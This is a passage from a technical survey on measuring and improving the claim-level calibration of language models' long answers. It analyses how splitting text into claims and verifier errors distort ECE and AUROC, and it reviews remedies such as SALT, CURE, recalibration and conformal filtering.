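| Closeness, original formula | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Closeness, rescaled | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The duplicate lowers A's score under one formula and raises B's score under the other. It doesn't affect the support share, which is calculated separately for each claim.

PageRank, another score from the same graph, reacts even more strongly to the number of claims. It is the long-run share of time that a random walk spends at each node, so the scores in a graph add up to 1. The merged graph for a typical biography by Gemini-2.5-Flash had about 66 claims, which puts the average score near 0.01. PageRank's ECE was 0.71, almost the same as the model's claim accuracy of 0.72, as expected if nearly every score were close to zero. Splitting the text more finely would lower the scores further. PageRank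 still ranked the claims usefully, with an AUROC of 0.77.

Closeness was much better calibrated in the same experiments, with an ECE of 0.09–0.21 on biographies. On AUROC, the best graph scores beat the simpler entailment score in seven of ten comparisons, but never by more than about 0.01. Jiang and colleagues had reported a larger advantage, an average relative gain of 6.8% on a related ranking measure. They wanted to filter out false claims, so they evaluated ranking rather than calibration.

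### Asking the model for a judgment

P(True) and stated ratings depend on the text of the claim and the prompt around it, and don't need other answers or a span of tokens. A model can give a long claim the same score as each of its parts, or even a higher one.

The earlier comparison of claims and sentences by Bouchard and colleagues suggested that stated confidence barely reacts to added content. Their figures allow a rough check, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if every bin is overconfident. For Gemini-2.5-Flash on biographies, this upper limit is 0.93 for claims and 0.91 for sentences. Across the five models and both sets of questions, moving from claims to sentences changed the limit by between −0.07 and +0.04, while accuracy fell by 0.16 to 0.30. The limit should be close to the real average for models that are mostly overconfident.

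The response scale may hide some of the models' reaction to how a claim is written. The models chose from six phrases, with none between "Very good chance (80%)" and "Almost certain (100%)". Five independent claims that are each 95% likely have a 77% chance of all being true. A perfectly informed model would therefore move by only one phrase, from 100% to 80%, when the claims were combined, and smaller differences would not show.

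How a model is asked for its confidence also affects the result. In *Atomic Calibration*, asking Llama 3 8B for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of using P(True) lowered its ECE on LongFact from 0.143 to 0.035, but the same change raised Mistral 7B's ECE on biographies. Adding the topic to the prompt also changed P(True), as described earlier.

Paraphrase could have a similar effect. P(True) is the probability of one word after a specific text, so replacing "won" with "received" changes the input even if it doesn't change the facts. *Atomic Calibration* and Bouchard and colleagues scored each claim in a single wording, so their calibration figures include any error from the decomposer's phrasing. If that error were random, it would partly cancel when researchers average the claims in a bin. But a decomposer tends to write all its claims in the same short, flat style, and if that style raises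 P(True) relative to the original prose, the errors will all be in the same direction.

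## How the split changes the correctness labels

The wording of a claim can change its label as well as its confidence score. As earlier sections described, an ambiguous name or an added detail can flip a label. Most studies take their labels from a verifier, which can also mislabel a clear claim. How often it does so depends on how much the claim contains and what evidence comes with it.

### How label errors affect calibration figures

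A verifier can reject a true claim or accept a false one. Let $a$ be the share of claims that are really true, $m$ the share of true claims that the verifier rejects, and $f$ the share of false claims that it accepts. The measured accuracy is then

$$a(1-m) + (1-a)f.$$

With $a = 0.70$, $m = 0.10$ and $f = 0.60$, the measured accuracy is $0.63 + 0.18 = 0.81$. A model that gives every claim a confidence of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, but these labels make it look 11 points underconfident. The two kinds of mistake can also cancel. If $f$ were 0.23, the measured accuracy would be almost exactly 0.70 even though about 14% of the labels were wrong.

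When confidence varies from claim to claim, the same verifier can make a model look underconfident at some scores and overconfident at others. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated and $m$ and $f$ are the same at every score. Among claims with a confidence of $\beta$, the measured accuracy is

$$\beta(1-m) + (1-\beta)f = f + (1-m-f)\,\beta.$$

With the values above, this is $0.6 + 0.3\beta$. Measured accuracy is 0.75 for claims scored 0.5 and about 0.89 for claims scored 0.95. The model looks underconfident below a score of about 0.86 and overconfident above it.

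Label errors usually reduce AUROC too. Let $q_1$ be the share of really true claims among those labelled supported, and $q_0$ the share among those labelled unsupported. If the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the confidence scores,

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (q_1 - q_0)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5).$$

In the example, $q_1 = 0.63/0.81 = 0.78$ and $q_0 = 0.07/0.19 = 0.37$, so a true AUROC of 0.80 would come out as 0.62.

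### Grader agreement on claims and sentences

The grading check by Bouchard and colleagues suggests that $m$ and $f$ vary with how a text is split, so researchers may not be able to estimate them once and correct for them. For each of four answering models, GPT-4o regraded 400 sentences and 400 claims, half of which the original grader, Gemini-2.5-Flash, had marked correct.

The graders' higher agreement on claims, mentioned earlier, also shows in Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

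$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, which is 0.5 in this sample. Kappa was 0.78–0.84 for claims and 0.63–0.70 for sentences. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that claims are more precisely defined, while a sentence may mix correct and incorrect claims.

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of grader could matter. On text by Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-4o accepted about 91% of the claims that Gemini had accepted and 7% of those it had rejected. For sentences, the figures were about 76% and 13%. If these rates held for all the biographies, replacing Gemini with GPT-4o as the grader would change about 9% of claim labels and 18% of sentence labels. But accuracy would fall by about five points in both cases, from 0.72 to 0.67 for claims and from 0.46 to 0.42 for sentences, because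 more of the changes to sentence labels cancel out. Comparing only average accuracy would therefore hide how much less reliable the sentence labels are.

High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, since both graders could make the same mistake. Kappa also can't separate $m$ from $f$.

### The claim size that suits a verifier

Smaller claims are not always easier for a verifier. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* studies this with the atomicity measure mentioned earlier, defined as

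$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of pieces of information}).$$

A claim with one nontrivial fact has an atomicity of 0, a claim with two has 1, and a claim with four has 2. The researchers merged human-written facts from the FActScore data in pairs, then kept merging the results until they reached an atomicity of 4. They also split single facts into partly trivial pieces, such as "String exists", and assigned these an atomicity of −1.

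For each claim $c$, they recorded the verifier's confidence in its own verdict:

$$\mathrm{Conf}(c) = |P(\text{True}) - P(\text{False})|.$$

The verifier's confidence in its verdict is different from the answering model's confidence that the claim is true. A verifier that gives a claim a 5% chance of being true and a 95% chance of being false rejects it with a confidence of 0.90. The answering model may also have given the claim 0.90, but as its confidence that the claim is true.

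Verifiers were most confident at different claim sizes. With retrieved evidence, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama was most confident on claims with two facts, compared with one for Llama 3 and four for T5. Confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.88 across datasets, claim sizes and verifiers, so the researchers used it as a training signal that needs no ground-truth labels.

Dynamic decomposition trains a small network to decide whether to split a claim further. If so, a large language model divides the claim in two. The reward is the verifier's average confidence when judging the two parts minus its confidence when judging the original claim. Suppose the verifier gives a claim a 70% chance of being true, which is a confidence of 0.40. After the split, it gives one part 95% and the other 20%, for confidences of 0.90 and 0.60. The average is 0.75, so the reward is 0.35. Splitting continues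 until the network decides to leave every remaining claim whole.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the verdicts are correct, and the results differed between the two datasets. For claims with two or four facts from PerplexityAI, the method raised verification accuracy by an average of 0.12. On claims from ChatGPT it raised the verifier's confidence, but the paper describes the gain in accuracy as negligible. For claims with four facts, the published accuracy actually fell below that of every other decomposer:

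| How the verifier worked | ChatGPT: other decomposers | ChatGPT: dynamic | PerplexityAI: other decomposers | PerplexityAI: dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With retrieved evidence | 0.81–0.89 | 0.65 | 0.41–0.60 | 0.66 |
| With worked examples | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.38–0.39 | 0.46 |
| From memory alone | 0.80–0.84 | 0.51 | 0.38–0.39 | 0.42 |

The paper attributes the difference to ChatGPT's claims being more complex and harder for a small verifier to check. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that finer splitting gives the verifier more chances to reject a claim. A merged claim passes only if the verifier accepts every part. All four other decomposers scored exactly 0.835 on ChatGPT's claims with worked examples, which is what would happen if the verifier rejected every claim and 83.5% of them were false. A method that splits less will tend to accept more claims, which raises accuracy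 where most claims are true and lowers it where most are false.

A later test also found that dynamic decomposition led the verifier to accept too many unsupported answers. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* applied it to long answers by Microsoft Copilot, where it produced an average of only 1.7 claims per answer. The verifier then accepted 94% of the supported answers but rejected only 8% of the unsupported ones. The paper's own decomposer produced 31 claims per answer, and a different verifier using those claims accepted 61% of the supported answers and rejected 50% of the unsupported ones.

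These rates are for whole answers and come from different verifiers, so they don't isolate the effect of claim size. But if they applied to a set of claims of which 70% were true, the measured accuracy would be 93% in the first pipeline and 58% in the second. A confidence of 0.70 would look 23 points too low in the first and 12 points too high in the second.

Rewarding correct verdicts does not fully solve the problem. When *Distill and Align* rewarded its decomposer only for output format and for how well the verifier's probabilities matched the correct labels, the average number of claims on PerplexityAI text fell from 2.0 to 1.5. Macro F1, which averages performance on supported and unsupported text, rose from 67.5% to 72.7%, but it fell from 68.6% to 64.9% on FELM, a dataset of ChatGPT answers outside the training data. The decomposer had apparently learned a claim size that suited the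 training data but did not transfer well. Adding initial training on examples from a larger model and a reward for claim quality brought macro F1 on FELM back up to 67.2%.

### Whether splitting makes verification more accurate

Splitting can help because a verifier may overlook one false detail among several true ones in a long sentence. It can also hurt because each new claim is another chance for the decomposer or the verifier to make a mistake.

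In an invented example, a verifier that reads whole sentences accepts 85% of true ones and rejects 60% of those with one false detail. When it reads single claims, it accepts 95% of true ones and rejects 80% of false ones. Its mistakes are independent, and a sentence passes only if all its claims do. In the last two rows, the decomposer also damages 5% of the claims, for instance by dropping a qualifier, and the verifier always rejects the damaged claims.

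| Unit that the verifier reads | True sentences accepted | False sentences rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 85% | 60% | 72.5% |
| 5 claims, none damaged | 77% | 84% | 80.5% |
| 5 claims, 5% damaged | 60% | 87% | 73.6% |
| 10 claims, 5% damaged | 36% | 92% | 64.2% |

Splitting a sentence into five claims helps if the decomposer makes no mistakes, but a 5% error rate removes almost all of the benefit. Splitting further gives a worse result than reading the whole sentence.

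Published results show both gains and losses from splitting. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Hu, Long and Wang found in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2025) that splitting helps weak verifiers more than strong ones because it gives them simpler claims. *Distill and Align* repeats some of their figures for two prompts with the same 8-billion-parameter decomposer. Balanced accuracy here is the average in the last column of the table above, so a verifier that guesses scores 50%. On FELM, balanced accuracy was 53.9% with the FActScore prompt, which produced 8.9 claims per answer, and 59.6% with the VeriScore prompt, which produced 6.7. On the long Copilot answers, it was 50.2% with the FActScore prompt, which produced 73 claims, and 52.2% with the VeriScore prompt, which produced 28.

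*MiniCheck* (2024) found little benefit from splitting. It combined ten datasets in which people had labelled claims against documents, and tested fact-checking models on the claims both whole and split into smaller ones, typically two to four each. A split claim passed only if all its parts did. Splitting raised GPT-4's average balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6%, while its running cost roughly doubled. Among seven smaller models, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2.

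Even a strong verifier of 2024, GPT-4, made many labelling errors. Balanced accuracy equals $1 - (m+f)/2$, so GPT-4's score of 75.3% means that $m$ and $f$ add up to about 0.49, but the score alone doesn't determine either value. If $m$ is 0.10 and $f$ is 0.39, a set of claims that is 70% true has a measured accuracy of 75%. If the two values are swapped, the measured accuracy is 46%. A verifier with a good published score can therefore bias calibration figures in either direction.

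More recently, *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) found large gains from splitting. It used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the decomposer and a fine-tuned version of the same model as the verifier. The prompt instructs the model to keep names, numbers and reporting verbs, and a second step repairs claims that still combine several statements. The paper compares this method with a FActScore-style prompt and with no splitting. The table gives the accuracy on five fact-checking datasets.

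| Dataset | No splitting | CREDENCE | FActScore-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.898 | 0.900 | 0.809 |
| PubHealth | 0.688 | 0.699 | 0.686 |
| LIAR-PLUS | 0.511 | 0.670 | 0.583 |
| SciFact | 0.541 | 0.799 | 0.754 |
| CovidFact | 0.691 | 0.712 | 0.494 |

Two SciFact claims illustrate how splitting can help. Both say that a gene variant has three effects on neurons, and they differ only in the third, which is either delaying or causing the degeneration of certain cells. Without splitting, the verifier accepted both claims, but it rejected the false version once the third effect was a separate claim.

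The size of the SciFact gain is harder to interpret. Of the 188 test claims, 124 were false, so rejecting every claim would have given 66% accuracy, higher than the result without splitting. The paper describes two rules for combining the verdicts on the parts, a majority vote in one place and rejection if any part fails in another. Under the second rule, splitting makes rejection more likely, which would raise accuracy on this dataset even if the verifier judged the parts no better. This can't fully explain the gain, because accuracy was well above 66% with both decomposers. The losses on FEVER and CovidFact with the FActScore-style prompt show that the same verifier can do much worse after a poor split.

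All these tests combine the verdicts on the parts into a verdict on a longer text. A claim-level calibration study uses the individual verdicts, so errors don't accumulate across claims in its labels. But a sentence-level test can't show how often the individual verdicts are right. A verifier may reject a false sentence by failing a true claim and passing the false one, which counts as a success at the sentence level but gives two wrong labels at the claim level.

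### Evidence matched to each claim

The results conflict partly because splitting can change what evidence the verifier sees. *MiniCheck* gave the verifier the same document before and after splitting in nearly all its tests, and notes that smaller claims may still be needed for finding the right documents. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of claims about numbers, found that splitting helped most with claims for which the evidence conflicted, and attributes this to better retrieval for partly correct claims. For example, a search for the claim about the year of Lena Varga's medal is more likely to find that year than a search for a whole sentence about her career.

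Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, directly tested the effect of evidence. They split 399 complex claims from tweets about five news events into 1,169 parts. People labelled each part and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. Qwen3-14B then judged the whole claims, except those the articles couldn't settle. In some conditions the model received all the evidence repeated after each part, and in others only the sentences marked for that part.

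| What the model received | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, all evidence | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| Parts with correct labels, all evidence repeated | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Parts with correct labels, matched evidence | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| Parts without labels, all evidence repeated | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Parts without labels, matched evidence | 0.549 | 0.622 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only when each part has its own evidence and reliable labels. In their results, matching evidence to each part brought a clear gain only when the prompt also included the correct label for every part. Without those labels, macro F1 was lower than for the undivided claim, although balanced accuracy was slightly higher. A calibration study can't supply the labels in advance because the verifier has to produce them.

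On two other datasets, Akhter and colleagues had no matched evidence or correct labels for the parts. Giving the model the parts, with the same evidence repeated for each, lowered macro F1 by 0.067 on a large collection of fact-checked claims and made no significant difference on claims about COVID-19.

The same study tested claim-level labels more directly by having Qwen3-14B label 240 parts as true, false or unverified, using all the evidence for the original claim. Qwen detected only 31% of the false parts, and only 28% of the parts it labelled false were actually false. These rates are imprecise because the sample contained only about 21 false parts. A graph-based model detected just 4% of the false parts. It labelled 35% of all parts unverified, compared with 16% for Qwen, so an evaluation that dropped unverified claims would keep different claims depending on the verifier.

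The verifiers in these 2026 experiments have 7 to 14 billion parameters. Stronger current models may gain less from simpler claims, as Hu and colleagues found for the stronger verifiers of their time, but they would still need evidence that addresses the claim.

### Errors that the confidence measure and the verifier share

The AUROC formula assumes that the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the confidence scores. This may be false if the answering model and the verifier learned the same misconception from similar training data. The answering model then gives a false claim a high score, and the verifier accepts the claim.

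Suppose a model gives 80 claims a confidence of 0.9 and another 20 a confidence of 0.5, and that 60 claims in the first group and 10 in the second are true. The table compares the correct labels with those from two verifiers that each accept 12 of the 30 false claims.

| Labels | Measured accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 12 false claims accepted, spread evenly over both groups | 82% | 0.08 | 0.58 |
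| 12 false claims accepted, all with a confidence of 0.9 | 82% | 0.00 | 0.72 |

Both verifiers make the same number of mistakes. The one whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's confidence slightly reduces AUROC, but the one that shares the model's mistakes makes the model look perfectly calibrated and better at separating true from false claims than it is.

In the extreme case, the answering model verifies its own claims from memory. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* includes a setup in which the verifier is simply asked whether a claim is true, which is essentially the question behind P(True). If the same model produced both the confidence score and the label this way, every claim labelled true would score higher than every claim labelled false, so AUROC would be 1 regardless of which claims are actually true.

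Retrieved evidence makes shared errors less likely because the source can contradict a false belief that the verifier shares with the answering model. But if the evidence doesn't address the claim, the verifier may rely on what it learned in training. A split that leads to poor retrieval could therefore increase shared errors as well as ordinary ones. The source can also cause shared errors, for example if the answering model learned a mistake from the same Wikipedia article that the verifier uses.

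Bouchard and colleagues also considered whether Gemini-2.5-Flash might favour its own text when grading. Its agreement with GPT-4o was nearly the same on its own answers ($\kappa$ of 0.84 for claims and 0.63 for sentences) as on GPT-4o's (0.84 and 0.66), which suggests little favouritism. The grading prompt also included the relevant Wikipedia article, so the grader had less need to rely on memory. However, two graders that make the same mistake will agree, and the check didn't compare grading errors with confidence scores. The check is therefore weak evidence about whether shared errors made the confidence measures look better calibrated.

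## Measuring and reducing the distortion

If two studies report different calibration figures, the cause may be the decomposer or the answers. A researcher can isolate the decomposer's effect by splitting the same answers with different decomposers.

### A test with fixed answers

The test has four steps:

1. Generate the answers once and save them, along with any resampled answers that the confidence measure needs.
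2. Split the saved answers with each decomposer. Run one decomposer twice, because a language model may split the same text differently each time, and the difference between the two runs shows how much variation to expect by chance.
3. Score every claim with the same confidence measure, and label it with the same verifier and source of evidence.
4. Report the number of claims, accuracy, ECE and AUROC for each decomposer, with intervals from resampling whole answers.

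The same test can evaluate a proposed remedy, such as molecular facts, Core or dynamic decomposition, by treating it as one more decomposer.

These figures give the total effect of a change. To find out whether the effect came from the scores or the labels, the researcher can pair claims that state the same fact in two wordings, such as "She won the medal" and "Lena Varga won the Brandt Medal", and then swap only the scores or only the labels. Suppose there are 100 such pairs. The model gives every claim a confidence score of 0.80 in the old wording and 0.70 in the new one, and the verifier accepts 65 of the old claims and 72 of the new ones.

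| Scores | Labels | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| New | Old | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Old | New | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| New | New | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

Rescoring with the old labels lowers the gap between confidence and accuracy by 0.10, and relabelling with the old scores lowers it by 0.07. Doing both lowers it by 0.17. ECE also falls by 0.10 and 0.07 in the two mixed rows, but by only 0.13 overall, because the model goes from overconfident to slightly underconfident. The mixed rows help explain a change, but they aren't estimates of calibration. If the new wording changes a claim's meaning slightly, they pair a score for one statement with a label for another.

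Claims without a match in the other decomposer's list need separate treatment, whether only one decomposer extracted them or one decomposer split or merged them. Reporting their number, average confidence and accuracy shows how much of the total change comes from differences between the lists.

This design combines parts of several studies, none of which carried out all of it. Wanner and colleagues ran different decomposers on the same texts but collected no confidence scores. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compared confidence measures on fixed claims and labels. A brief search found no study that crosses several decomposers with several confidence measures. The closest is an experiment by Bouchard and colleagues, who applied several measures to both sentences and claims from the same answers. They extracted claims with only one model and acknowledge that using another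 could change both the figures and the relative performance of the methods.

### SALT: long answers with known units

Another approach is to use tasks that don't need a decomposer. The matrix task described earlier belongs to SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), a benchmark by Amit and colleagues. Its main results cover six tasks, and every question has exactly one correct long answer:

| Task | What the model has to write |
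|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices |
| Kronecker product | A larger matrix that contains every product of an entry from one matrix and an entry from another |
| Code | The output of a Python function for a given input |
| First-order logic | All variables whose truth value follows from a set of formulas, with their values |
| DNA translation | The complement of a DNA sequence, letter by letter |
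| Multi-needle | All the words of one category in a passage, such as animals, in order |

The model marks the start and end of its final answer. A program splits the answer at commas, spaces or similar separators and checks whether each unit exactly matches the correct unit in the same position. Amit and colleagues evaluated both these small units and larger ones, such as the rows of a matrix. Most of their confidence measures use the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, so they can score a unit without rewording it.

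Confidence scores from more than 50 models ranked larger units more accurately than smaller ones, although ECE was similar for both sizes. In comparisons limited to units from the same answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 on the smaller units. Bouchard and colleagues found the opposite effect of size in prose, so smaller units are not consistently easier or harder to rank.

The matching rule may explain part of SALT's result. If a model leaves out one word from a list, every later word is in the wrong position and counts as an error, even though high confidence in those words was justified. When Amit and colleagues aligned the answers allowing for such gaps, measured accuracy rose, especially on the logic task. The difference in ranking between small and large units was small for DNA but much larger for multi-needle, and Amit and colleagues don't claim to have a full explanation.

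The best confidence measures were often the same for both unit sizes. Summing the log-probabilities of a unit's tokens gave the best AUROC. Measures based on token probabilities also did better than asking the model for its confidence. Models trained to reason were more accurate and had lower ECE than otherwise identical models, but their median AUROC was about 5% lower. In a statistical analysis, their higher accuracy explained the lower ECE, with no sign of a separate benefit from reasoning.

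SALT also avoids the label errors that pull AUROC towards 0.5. Amit and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the labels in a balanced test are wrong at random, a perfect AUROC falls to 0.90. If the errors affect the units where they do the most damage, AUROC could fall by as much as 0.20. A decomposer that causes many label errors could therefore hide real differences between the best confidence measures.

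But SALT can't show how decomposition affects ordinary prose, because a matrix entry has no pronoun to resolve, no hedge to drop and only one acceptable wording. Researchers also can't find the decomposer's share of the error by subtracting SALT's results from results on biographies, because multiplying matrices and recalling facts are different abilities. Even among tasks with definite answers, the results transfer unevenly. The ranking of confidence measures on SALT's larger units agreed fairly well with their ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition (correlations of 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE), but only weakly with their ranking on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro.

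### CURE: a model that writes its own claims

Liu and Wang still use claims but have the answering model write them. Their method, CURE, mentioned earlier, trains a model to list claims with confidence scores before it answers. The model first reasons about the question and notes what it is unsure of, then lists the claims. It writes the answer from the claims that score above a chosen threshold and shows the scores in the text.

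Training has three stages:

1. The model learns the format from examples in which another model has corrected the confidence scores. Claims that VeriScore finds supported get more than 0.8, inconclusive ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones close to 0. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, verifiable and consistent with the reasoning.
2. The model learns to prefer outputs with corrected confidence scores over outputs that have the same claims but worse scores.
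3. Reinforcement learning rewards true claims. The reward applies only to the words of the claims, so this stage doesn't directly train the confidence scores.

Liu and Wang separated the last two stages because training for accuracy and calibration together made the model overconfident, with about 95% of its confidence scores above 0.9.

The table shows the results for biographies with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

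| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| After learning the format from examples | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| After reinforcement learning for relevance and verifiability | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| After training on confidence | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| After training on accuracy | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

On the other two main test sets, AUROC improved from 0.541 to 0.667 on FactBench and from 0.591 to 0.669 on LongFact. Accuracy on LongFact rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

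Training on confidence raised the accuracy of biographies by more than 15 points, although each pair of training outputs contained the same claims. The model must therefore have changed which claims it wrote as well as how it scored them. Some of the fall in ECE at this stage, from 0.438 to 0.195, may come from the change in claims rather than from better scoring.

The first row of the table, for the untrained model, is harder to compare with the others because the decomposer and the confidence measure changed along with the model. For CURE, Liu and Wang checked the claims the model had listed. For the untrained model, they extracted claims with VeriScore and calculated confidence from token probabilities. A fairer test would split the final answers of both models with the same decomposer.

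CURE makes clear which part of an answer each confidence score refers to, but the training examples and rewards now influence how large the claims are and what they include. In the last stage, each true claim earns 0.4 points and each false one loses 0.6. Stating a real award as one claim earns 0.4, while splitting it into the medal, the year and the reason earns 1.2. An invented award loses 0.6 as one claim and 1.8 as three. The reward could therefore encourage a model to split facts it is sure of and merge doubtful ones. The format asks for atomic claims, but the automated checks for relevance, verifiability and consistency might not prevent this.

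The final answer can also add a connection that is not in any of the listed claims, such as that Varga won the medal for her work on catalysts, and this connection has no confidence score.

### Recalibrating scores after extraction

A cheaper remedy is to leave the model alone and adjust its scores afterwards. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, apply two standard corrections to the scores of individual claims. For a single score $s$, both can be written as

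$$s' = \sigma\big(a \cdot \mathrm{logit}(s) + b\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s},$$

where $\sigma$ is the inverse of the logit function. Platt scaling fits both $a$ and $b$ to a set of labelled claims. Temperature scaling sets $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$ and fits only the temperature $T$. With $T = 2$, for example, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. If $a$ is positive, the order of the claims stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

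Abbasli and colleagues tested six models on TriviaQA and on TruthfulQA, whose questions are based on common misconceptions. GPT-4o-mini split each response into self-contained claims of at most 15 words. A manual check of 50 examples found extraction errors in up to about 12% of claims. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, the full method had an ECE of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for temperature scaling of whole-answer likelihoods, but its AUROC was worse (0.623 against 0.765). On TruthfulQA its ECE was 0.412, against 0.118 for the whole-answer method, because GPT-4o was confident in many false claims. The published results don't include claim scores before and after recalibration, so it isn't clear how much recalibration contributed.

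The study also found that when a decomposer processes the long trace that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes before its answer, it extracts many intermediate steps with poorly calibrated scores. Averaging these with the claims in the final answer obscures the confidence in that answer. For example, if four claims in the answer have a score of 0.9 and 36 intermediate claims have a score of 0.5, the average is 0.54. The trace may also contain ideas the model considered and rejected, such as a wrong year, which would count as errors even though the answer doesn't repeat them. Abbasli and colleagues report that extracting claims only from the final answer consistently improved results, but they give no figures.

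A correction is fitted to how often claims with a given score are true, and that rate can change with the decomposer. Suppose a model gives every claim a score of 0.9, and 80% of single claims are true. If another decomposer merges these claims into pairs and errors are independent, 64% of the pairs are true, but the model still gives each pair 0.9.

| Correction fitted on | Applied to | Corrected score | Accuracy | Error |
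|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims | Single claims | 0.80 | 0.80 | None |
| Single claims | Pairs | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 too high |
| Pairs | Single claims | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.16 too low |
| Pairs | Pairs | 0.64 | 0.64 | None |

The error could be larger in practice. In the experiment by Bouchard and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Flash apparently stated about the same confidence for claims and sentences. A correction that lowered its average score for biography claims to their accuracy of 0.72 would therefore lower the average for sentences only to about 0.70. That is 24 points too high. Two prompts that both aim for atomic claims would probably differ less than sentences and claims do. A measure such as entailment, whose ECE hardly changed between claims and sentences, may also need less adjustment. Nobody seems to have tested a fitted correction on claims from a different decomposer.

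### Removing low-confidence claims

Confidence scores can also help shorten an answer. Bouchard and colleagues removed the claims with the lowest scores and had a language model rewrite the answer from the rest. When they removed half the claims from Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 0.72 to about 0.90.

Of every 100 claims, 72 are true and 28 are false. The filter removes about 27 of the true claims and 23 of the false ones, leaving about 45 true and 5 false. A reader who can't check the claims may prefer the shorter text, but an editor who will check them all loses more than a third of the true ones.

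When half of the claims are kept, the decomposer affects which ones, because it determines the list they are chosen from. In the earlier example with 60 substantive claims and 40 trivial ones, keeping the 50 highest scores would keep all 40 trivial claims and only 10 substantive ones. Accuracy would rise from 79% to about 93%, although the remaining substantive claims would be no more accurate than before. A fixed threshold, such as 0.8, avoids this problem, but its effect depends on what the scores mean for claims of a particular size.

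Bouchard and colleagues also tested whether a threshold chosen on one set of questions works on another. They used Llama-4's answers and judged each threshold by its F1 score, which combines the share of accepted claims that are true with the share of true claims that are accepted. For entailment scores on biography claims, F1 was 0.840 with a threshold chosen on biographies and 0.812 with one chosen on the science and geography questions. They conclude that thresholds transfer well. But accepting every claim would give about the same F1 as the borrowed threshold:

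$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.686}{1 + 0.686} \approx 0.81.$$

On the science and geography questions, even the threshold chosen on those questions did no better than accepting everything, so the test is weak evidence that a threshold remains useful elsewhere. The test also used the same decomposer throughout.

Filtering can make an answer more misleading in one respect, because the rewritten text sounds more certain without its doubtful parts and the reader can't see what the filter removed. Bouchard and colleagues recognize this risk, and their software also returns the original answer, the score of every claim and a record of which claims it kept.

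### Conformal guarantees

Choosing a threshold by hand doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to control how often a procedure fails. The user sets an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$, such as 0.2. The procedure is as follows:

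1. Collect $n$ example questions, have the model answer them, split the answers into claims, and score and label every claim.
2. For each answer $i$, find the lowest threshold $r_i$ that leaves only true claims.
3. Sort these $n$ thresholds from lowest to highest and choose the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Call it $\hat{\tau}$.
4. For a new question, remove every claim with a score below $\hat{\tau}$ and merge the rest into a text.

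In step 2, suppose an answer's claims have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the one scored 0.6 is false. To remove it, the threshold has to be just above 0.6, which also removes the true claim scored 0.4.

If the new question comes from the same source as the examples, its own safe threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list. It follows that

$$P(\text{every claim kept in the new answer is true}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

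With 50 examples and $\alpha = 0.2$, the method uses the 41st threshold, and the probability is at least $41/51 \approx 0.80$. This holds even if the confidence scores aren't calibrated, because poor scores only make the filter remove more claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method with GPT-4, which answered the questions, split the answers and merged the remaining claims. They hand-labelled the answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. On biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to 80%, while the filter kept around half of the claims. On search questions and mathematics problems, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter removed roughly a quarter of the claims for search questions and a tenth for mathematics problems.

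The guarantee is an average over questions and example sets, so the share of error-free answers can fall below 80% on some topics. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data in half at random, that share varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. An empty answer contains no false claim, so it also counts as a success. The guarantee is not a form of calibration, because a threshold that leaves 80% of answers free of errors doesn't mean that a claim scored 0.8 has an 80% chance of being true.

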